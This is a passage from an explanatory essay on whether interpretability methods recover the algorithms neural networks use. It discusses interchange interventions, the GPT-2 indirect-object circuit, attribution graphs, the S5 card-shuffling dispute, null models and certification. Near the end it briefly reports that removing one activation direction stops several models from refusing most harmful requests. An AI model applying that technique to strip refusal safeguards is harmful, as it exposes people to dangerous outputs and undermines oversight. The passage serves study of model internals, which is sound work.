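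The test also shows whether the network uses information, which a probe can't. If changing the source's last digit from 6 to 9 leaves the result at 12, the network uses no information about *c* from *L*₁, even if a probe can read *c* there.

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a small network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but it doesn't compute the answer in quite the same way as the simple model. The simple model has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 tests. The network fails six of them,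 so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

The bank could run this kind of test on SmartCredit. If it thinks the network computes a debt burden as an intermediate step, it can copy the relevant activations from another applicant's run into Lucie's and check whether the score changes as a simple formula predicts.

In 2021, Geiger and Lu's team tried the method on real language models, using pairs of sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not", which make it hard to tell whether one sentence follows from the other. A model based on BERT got 88% of new pairs right, and an older type of network got 46%. The team hypothesized that the models used a tree-shaped procedure that works out how matching phrases relate and combines the results. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed this procedure and that the older network did not follow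 it at all.

### Searching for the part that carries a variable

In the addition example, we took it for granted that we knew where *L*₁ was. In a real network, researchers have to search for it, and the variable may not sit in any particular neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead. Their miniature network has two neurons, which turn a pair of inputs (each 0 or 1) through 20 degrees:

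*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8. This happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88.

Suppose *h*₁ carries the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first input should then give "true". But if we overwrite *h*₁ with its value from the source, 0.60, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false", so the hypothesis appears to be wrong. If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, however, the two coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. We can then swap the first coordinate and rotate the pair forward again to get (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". The network did carry the first input, but spread over both neurons.

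Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researchers choose a layer and the number of dimensions each variable may take up. The program rotates the activations from the base and source runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. Coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values. The program then compares the network's output with the simple model's prediction and adjusts the rotation in small steps to bring them closer, leaving the network and the simple model unchanged.

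Geiger and Wu's team tested distributed alignment search on a puzzle from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The team trained a small network until it solved the puzzle perfectly, and asked whether it first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the method found an alignment with 100% accuracy. The best alignment found by searching through groups of neurons had 60% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

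The result is more informative because the team also tested a rival procedure, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. The rival gives the same answers on every input, but its interchange intervention accuracy never rose above 55%. The researchers could therefore tell the two procedures apart by intervening inside the network. A realist needs this kind of difference if there is to be a fact about which procedure the network uses.

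In their other experiment, a perfect score was misleading. A version of BERT had to determine whether one sentence entails another, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Some of the sentences contained "not". The simple model had one variable for whether the first word ("taxi") entails the second ("car") and one for whether the sentence contains a negation. The alignment was perfect in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But Geiger and colleagues found that they could split the activations for "entails" into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second, with up to 98% accuracy. At that point BERT had stored the two words side by side, in what they call a "data structure", and had not yet computed whether one entails the other. The simple model was right about how those activations affected the answer but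 wrongly implied that BERT had already done this.

Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studied the language model Alpaca using a version that learns how many dimensions a variable needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes from similar tests that Meta's language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

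An interchange can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. In the example with two neurons, the failed swap produced the activations (0.60, 0.94), which none of the four inputs produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem. A flexible search can also succeed too easily. When Geiger and Wu's team ran theirs on untrained networks, the accuracy rose above chance once the layer was much larger than the input.

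### The circuit for indirect objects

Distributed alignment search starts with a procedure and looks for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Researchers can also find the parts of the network that matter first and then work out what they do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small and gave the most detailed account at the time of how a language model performs a natural task.

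"Interpretability in the Wild" studies sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them then hands something over. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To solve the task, it is enough to find all the names so far, drop any name that appears twice and output the one that remains.

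The team looked for this procedure among the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that copy information from earlier positions in the text. They worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced the signal from one head to a later part of the model with the signal that head would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, that connection mattered.

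The three heads that contributed most to the right answer give "Mary" about 59% of their attention on average, and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to. The researchers called them name movers. These heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four earlier heads. When the researchers replaced the signals from those four, the name movers' attention moved back towards "John". The four rely on still earlier heads that respond to the second "John" and pass on the position of the first. So the parts do roughly what the short procedure requires, although the model drops "John" by lowering the attention it gets rather than by removing it from a list.

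The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues froze every head outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar and unrelated names, so they could still supply information those sentences shared, such as that a name comes next. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as only about 80%, possibly because the model can prefer the right name to the wrong one and still rate some other word above both.

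The researchers also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the right name by looking for the one that is not repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team admits that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, but the circuit gave a reason to expect the errors.

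Other tests went less well. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over their function. The researchers added these heads to the circuit and then checked whether they had missed any others. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model should have the same effect on this preference. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the preference in the circuit and the preference in the model differed by up to 87% of the original preference.

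The account also leaves out a large part of GPT-2, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Disabling all but the first of these layers left the model unable to do the task. In the next larger version of GPT-2, some of the heads that directly influenced the output did not attend to either name, so the explanation may not hold even for a closely related model.

### Attribution graphs

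An attention head is a large part of a network, and many heads do several unrelated jobs. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to work with smaller parts, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method. It produces the graphs in which Dallas leads to Texas and Texas leads to Austin.

The method replaces a model's layers of neurons with a substitute that is easier to interpret. Like an autoencoder, the substitute uses sparse features, but it learns to predict the output of the neurons it replaces, and each feature can contribute to all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained substitutes with up to 10 million features for a small language model with 18 layers, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

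When the largest substitute replaced the small model's neurons, the model still predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or was more than 80% confident about, so the remaining prompts were somewhat difficult.

Because the substitute is often wrong, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt they study. They add a fixed error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they freeze the attention pattern at its values in the original model. The corrected version then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

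They then draw a graph whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting them. Because the researchers have frozen everything that would complicate the sum, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

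In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote its word's first letter in the right position, and the paths meet in features for "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but the researchers suspect that it matters by directing the model's attention. The method cannot explain this, because its graphs account for the information that moves from one word to another but not for why the model moved it.

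The error terms are another gap because they have arrows leading out but none leading in. A reader can see how much they contribute to the output but not what produced them. Their share can be large. The forum post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* scores simplified graphs for two questions about capital cities. On average, 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the features in these graphs, and the rest passed through what the graphs left out.

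Anthropic's researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, such as Dallas and "DAG", come from that quarter, so readers cannot simply generalise from them to how the model handles a typical prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the release of the tools for use on other models, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

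For the prompts where the graphs are readable, the best evidence comes from interventions on the original model. The researchers strengthened or weakened a feature's direction in the model's activations and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. This is the same kind of evidence that an interchange intervention gives, but the test is less strict, because the researchers checked only whether the changes went broadly in the right direction, not whether the output exactly matched a simple model's prediction.

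### What partial agreement means

The circuit keeps 87% of a preference, the substitute predicts the same next word as the network 50% of the time, and an alignment may pass 81% of its tests. These figures are hard to interpret if a network either implements an algorithm or doesn't. They also measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's average preference with the whole model's, so a sentence where the circuit's preference was too strong could cancel out one where it was too weak. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests an alignment passes, scores each case separately.

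According to Geiger and colleagues (2025), any measure of partial agreement involves three choices: how to compare two results, which interventions to try and how to summarise the outcomes. Suppose a network adds two digits correctly, and someone proposes a simple model of it that leaves out the carry, so that it gives 3 for 7 + 6. The simple model is exactly right for the 55 of the 100 pairs of digits that need no carrying, its average error is 4.5, and its largest error is 10. Which figure matters depends on the purpose. Someone using the explanation to rule out a dangerous failure should look at the worst case, and Geiger and colleagues accept that some inputs may need a perfectly faithful account while others do not.

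A figure below 100% can also mean that the network follows the procedure on some inputs and does something else on others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines this possibility in GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper tests each layer against several simple models, one for each stage the addition might have reached. In one model the layer still holds all three numbers separately, in others it has added two of them, and in the last it has the total. The results show how the sum progresses through the network. Where no single model fits well, the paper combines several.

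A realist can accept that a network uses different procedures for different inputs, since people also add 99 differently from 47. But the explanation must then specify in advance which inputs each procedure handles. Otherwise one could blame any failed prediction on another procedure, and no result could count against the explanation.

Méloux and Pimentel's team points out that an algorithm can reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy even if its intermediate steps differ from the network's, because the measure compares only final outputs. The team tested whether more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity would accept the known correct explanations of ten simulated systems and reject deliberately broken ones. The only reliable measures were those that intervened on the system, including on the parts the explanation leaves out, to check that those parts make no difference.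 The team built a measure with this check that got every case right and could reach an answer after as few as 30 interventions. However, the ten systems are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers already knew which parts of them matched which variables.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

An explanation can leave out nearly everything about a network and still be exactly true. Geiger and colleagues (2025) show this with a network whose weights they set by hand to solve the puzzle about pairs of objects. Their simple model of it has only seven variables: the four objects, a verdict for each pair and the final answer. It leaves out how the network compares two shapes, which is by subtracting numbers. Each object can have one of three shapes, and the model and the network agree on all 81 possible inputs. They also agree on every interchange, including all 531,441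 combinations of a base input with separate sources for the two verdicts.

Sometimes the less detailed description is better. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more detailed than "because it was red", but it wrongly implies that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Likewise, an explanation of a network can become more accurate by merging values that the network treats alike.

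But an explanation can easily be true if it claims very little. For example, a description of only how a network maps inputs to outputs is an exact abstraction of any network. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME works at this level, so it would give the same explanation for two models that behave alike, however different they are inside. A realist about algorithms therefore wants an explanation that is true and also describes some of the steps between input and output.

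Several such explanations can be true together if they differ only in detail. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by going through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. One model of it tracks every comparison, a coarser one tracks only the list after each pass, and a third gives only the sorted list. Each coarser model is an exact abstraction of the one before, and which to use depends on what one wants to know. But a model that adds *a* + *b* first and a model that adds *b* + *c* first differ in more than detail, because they predict different outputs for the same intervention.

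By this standard, the account of the circuit in GPT-2 small is partly incomplete and partly wrong. It leaves the layers of neurons unexplained, which the researchers acknowledged. It also makes false predictions about the steps themselves, because the circuit responds very differently from the model when someone removes the same heads from both. In an attribution graph, the error terms are omissions that a reader can see and measure. The frozen attention is harder to allow for, because a word such as "National" may look unimportant in the graph even if the model could not have produced the answer without it.

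## When several explanations fit the same network

Researchers can tell a network that adds *a* + *b* first from one that adds *b* + *c* first because the two respond differently to the same interchange intervention. Such a test is not always available. An explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can single out one setting of its parameters.

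Explanations that differ only in their level of detail, like the models of bubble sort, do not conflict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* therefore counts explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Too little evidence, or too many pathways

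*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces non-identifiability to two sources. One is underspecification, meaning there is too little evidence to separate the candidate explanations. It mostly affects methods that look for patterns without changing anything in the network, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The vector that fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well is a typical case. Better examples would help there, and the paper also recommends narrowing the range of explanations a method may return, for instance by allowing only simple probes.

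The other source is overdetermination, where a network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose SmartCredit has two units, A and B, that both switch on when an applicant has heavy debts, and that it rejects anyone for whom at least one of them is on. To test whether A alone is the circuit, a researcher switches B off and checks the decisions. They don't change, because A still switches on for every applicant with heavy debts. B alone also reproduces all of SmartCredit's decisions when A is switched off, and so do A and B together, so all three circuits pass the test.

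Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied and excludes the pair, which is the only complete answer. The two units play exactly the same role, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. A researcher can recover the pair by taking an applicant without debts and switching A on by hand. The network rejects her, although the circuit with only B predicts acceptance. Switching on B instead refutes the circuit with only A in the same way.

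One well-chosen intervention decided between these explanations, which more data of the same kind could never have done. But this example was easy because we knew where to intervene. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads in GPT-2, backup heads that nobody had known about took over. A pathway may also work only for some inputs, and finding interventions that expose such pathways is an open problem.

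### An exhaustive search of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where several explanations fit a network equally well, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned to output "true" if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

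They started by listing the network's subnetworks and keeping the many that gave the right answer for every input on their own. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, treating some ranges of activation as "true" and others as "false" so that every step came out right. A single subnetwork had several valid readings.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to search all groups of neurons for the algorithms' intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, each in several places. So they found no unique circuit, interpretation of a circuit, algorithm or location.

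Some of these ties are harmless. If a network does the same calculation twice, the same algorithm can be in two places, and both reports are true. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are a more serious problem for a realist. One can object that this network has only four possible inputs, so each variable can be tested on only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. A task with millions of inputs would give it more. But a large network also has vastly more groups of neurons that might match a wrong algorithm, too many for anyone to search.

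### A dispute about shuffling cards

Researchers have also arrived at rival explanations without looking for them. Several teams studied networks that receive two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call the group S₅, and there are 14,400 pairs of them. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, each of which adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second.

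In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones, and S₅ has seven of these.

A clock is a simpler example, because its matrices are rotations. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, rotate by 270° and then by 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To read off the answer, try each hour by rotating back and computing 2 cos θ for the angle θ that remains. For 2 o'clock, nothing remains and the score is 2. For 3 o'clock, 30° remains and the score is about 1.7. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the same with shuffles. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*)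 and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and gives each possible answer *c* the score

tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal and *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*. This score is highest when *c* = *ab*.

They had good evidence for this algorithm. The scores it predicts for two of the representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%. Deleting the activations that carried ρ(*ab*) for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained on six other groups passed similar checks. However, ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the main set of neurons, and the researchers did not fully work out how those neurons multiply matrices.

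### The same networks, explained by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. They noticed that many neurons took only a few distinct values. One neuron, for example, might test whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if it moves that card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if the card it moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively.

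If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second fetches the card from place 2, the contributions are −2 and 2, which cancel. If the second fetches the card from place 1 instead, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out a move from place 5 to place 1. A negative sum would rule it out too, but the neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such moves, one for each pair of places, and knowing which are ruled out determines the shuffle. The 24 shuffles that move the card from place 5 to place 2 form a coset, which explains the paper's title.

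The team trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. Over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the shuffles that leave one card alone. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

Stander and colleagues then argued against the matrix account. They found no sign that the network looked up or multiplied matrices, except for a 1 × 1 matrix that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had seen in the scores would also appear in a network that counted shared cosets. The two accounts cannot describe the same algorithm, because S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. Neurons that tracked the same coset had similar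 effects on the output, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of the same type, although they often belonged to the same representation.

They also ran interventions, and the coset account predicts all of the results. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the sign for both shuffles left it at 100%. Replacing each neuron's activation function with the absolute value, so that negative sums counted as well, lowered the loss.

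### What the unified account settled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. In the most common four-dimensional representation, the 120 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in the same way that the shuffles rearrange five cards. Each neuron depends on a pair of these vectors, so its numbers come from one representation and are also constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties must have this form.

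Both teams had described the neurons correctly, but neither had shown how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain the multiplication, and the coset account did not specify which of many possible values the neurons use. The new account also explains why the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one, because the smallest suitable sets of vectors have 5 and 10 members.

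Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is without running it on all 14,400 pairs. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's. It then calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network differs too much from the real one for the proof to work.

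The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A similar program based only on cosets could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks. This is weak evidence against the coset account because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the coset program's calculation may have been too pessimistic.

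They also repeated the interventions on networks that do arithmetic on a clock with 53 hours. Since 53 is prime, the hours form a group whose only subgroups are itself and the zero element, so a network cannot use the coset algorithm there. Reversing one sign still reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both left it at 99.69%, and taking the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. Because the interventions give the same results without the mechanism, they are poor evidence for it. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the neurons of such clock networks learn approximate cosets, sets of numbers that behave almost like cosets. If so, the 53-hour networks use a relative of the coset algorithm, which makes them a weaker control.

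The unified account gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, and on inspection many of these did not match it. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons of a representation varied, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) accepts that Wu and colleagues unified the two accounts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves, under idealised training, that each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, which Chughtai and colleagues had only observed. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still an open problem which representations a network ends up with and how likely each is.

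The dispute is mostly encouraging for a realist. The rival accounts were underspecified, and closer study of the weights produced a better account that explains why both had looked right. But it took three teams to get this far on networks with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

### When the map does the work

To search for algorithms in larger networks, researchers need an alignment, a map that translates activations into an algorithm's variables. Geiger and Wu's team allowed only rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

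The proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that some setting of a layer's activations leads to each possible output. If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them, and then the value of any variable in the algorithm. After an interchange, the map can translate the new values into activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Under this standard, SmartCredit would count as weighing Lucie's debts against her income before looking at her late payments, and also as doing these steps in the reverse order.

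Sutter and colleagues tested this in experiments. On the puzzle about matching pairs of objects, nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing gives 50%. On the task with Mary and John, their maps reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. However, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler during training, so a map's simplicity seems to provide information that accuracy does not.

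Researchers could allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and the theorem would no longer apply. But doing so assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Researchers may then miss an algorithm that the network really uses. If they allow any map, though, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two risks.

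A realist can accept the restriction to linear maps as part of the claim, which becomes that the network computes a certain variable and stores it linearly. A good score supports both parts together, but a bad score does not show which part is wrong. Even rotations scored above chance on some untrained networks, so researchers still need to try the same kind of map on an untrained network.

### Comparing with random networks

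*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model whose weights are all random. It fed the model 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for patterns that correlated with positive or negative reviews. Some passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

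The mistake with the correlations is easy to correct. If one tests hundreds of patterns at that threshold, about one in twenty will pass by luck, and statisticians have standard ways to adjust for this. The probe is harder to dismiss because it works. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can detect words such as "awful" even if the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

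*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes to compare the trained network with many null models, in this case copies with fresh random weights. The p-value, which is small if random networks rarely do as well as the trained one, is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and with 20 copies it is just below 0.05. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The difference between comparing with guessing and comparing with random copies suggests that much of the earlier evidence that BERT "encodes" grammar came from the words themselves.

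A third test used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that represent each word before any layer processes it accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and clearly better by the end.

This reply should suit a realist, since false discoveries are a bigger problem for a realist than for a pragmatist. The paper takes the pragmatist side, but points out that nobody can recover the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out. Null models eliminate explanations that would fit anything, but they don't identify a single correct explanation, because two incompatible explanations can both do better on a trained network than on a random one. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report how uncertain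 they are and list all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method returned.

The choice of null model also matters. Random weights show whether training made a difference, and a partly trained network shows when. The networks trained on the 53-hour clock were a more specific null model, because they had learned their task but could not use exact cosets. Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have also given similar results on random and trained networks, so the problem is not limited to probes.

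### Choosing by simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between rival explanations by their explanatory virtues, qualities such as simplicity that scientists look for when several hypotheses fit the data. The card-shuffling networks are a good example. The unified account, which Jaburi worked on, explains two sets of findings at once. Its proof is also faster, which is a rough sign of simplicity, because a program can skip most of the calculations only if the explanation has captured a real regularity.

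Yet that account was the simplest complete explanation available for all 100 networks, and it was wrong about many of them. Those networks had larger weights and a higher loss, presumably because training had got stuck in a worse solution. Simplicity is a good guide to networks that training has made simple, but researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it is one of them.

It can also be hard to tell what counts as simple. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to tend to learn representations with fewer dimensions, but found that they often did not. Wu and colleagues showed that the tendency instead follows the size of the smallest set of vectors for each representation. By that measure the networks did tend to learn simpler representations, but nobody could have known it was the right measure before understanding the mechanism.

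Simplicity also does not always narrow the options to one explanation. It gives no grounds for choosing between units A and B, or among the many minimal circuits that Méloux and colleagues found. A realist can use simplicity to decide which explanation to test first, but needs some reason to think that training favours simple solutions before treating simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true.

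### Claiming only what the rivals share

Joshi and colleagues offer a more modest, structuralist reading, in which researchers claim only what all the fitting explanations have in common. For the card-shuffling networks, someone who had said in 2023 that each neuron draws on one representation and is nearly constant on cosets, but had made no claim about the algorithm, would have had nothing to retract. Both patterns held in all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those they could not explain.

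The common ground is often much smaller. The three circuits in the SmartCredit example share no unit, so a structuralist can say only that the network needs at least one of A and B. The two algorithms for "exactly one input is true" share little apart from their answers. If researchers allow any alignment map, every algorithm with the right outputs fits, and these algorithms share only those outputs, which Alfred would have accepted from the start.

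A realist can accept this reading, because it still treats the shared structure as true of the network. But the realist then has to give up the claim that made realism about algorithms interesting, that the network takes certain steps in a certain order. The reading also depends on having a complete list of competing explanations. Researchers who have thought of only two may assume that all the explanations share a feature that a third would contradict.

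### What finite experiments can certify

Researchers can also ask in advance whether any experiment could settle a claim. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a formula for this. For every claim about how a network computes, there are possible networks of which the claim is false, and the closest of these is the hardest to rule out. Let *D* be the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides against it, if the researchers choose their interventions as well as possible. If they accept a probability α of certifying a false claim, they need on average at least

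ln(1/α) / *D*

interventions. With α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01, that is about 300. If *D* is zero, some network that falsifies the claim gives the same results in every available experiment, and no number of experiments will help.

In one example, two small networks, one with loops and one without, produce identical outputs at the moment of measurement, so input-output tests can never show which is which. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other after about 17 trials.

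The paper's main claims have the form "some set of at most *k* attention heads carries the answer". In the task with Mary and John, the researchers replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their outputs on a prompt that calls for a different name. They counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to that name more than 90% of the time. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting points. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at the task. The smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. In each of those five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient, so the test gave a single location for the answer.

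Before testing seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, the researchers recorded their claims and how many interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. One example is enough to show that some set of heads is sufficient, but to show that no smaller set is, researchers have to rule out every one. This took about 1,000 interventions for all single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for all pairs. The number of interventions also rises steeply as the best set gets closer to the 90% threshold, quadrupling each time the distance halves.

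Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the result. A claim that was false by half a percentage point still passed this kind of test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. No such claim received a certificate in 3,600 attempts. Certification also worked for refusals. In five models, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that removing one direction from the activations stops the model from refusing most harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of these requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards.

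A realist can fully accept these certificates, but they show where an answer is, not how the model arrived at it. The two or three heads carry the name at the last step. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described also cover the steps that find the name, and that part of their account is the most open to rival explanations. To certify an algorithm in the same way, researchers would have to rule out every network that follows a different one. He and colleagues could do something comparable for sets of heads only because those sets are easy to list.

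## The view that explanations should be judged by their use

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what someone needs it for, and do not think anybody has to settle first whether it describes the network's one true algorithm. For example, He and colleagues could certify which attention heads carry a name at the last step of a sentence. That is all someone needs to change the name, but it explains very little about how the model found it. Philosophers developed versions of this pragmatic view long before interpretability researchers adopted it.

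### Accepting a theory without believing it

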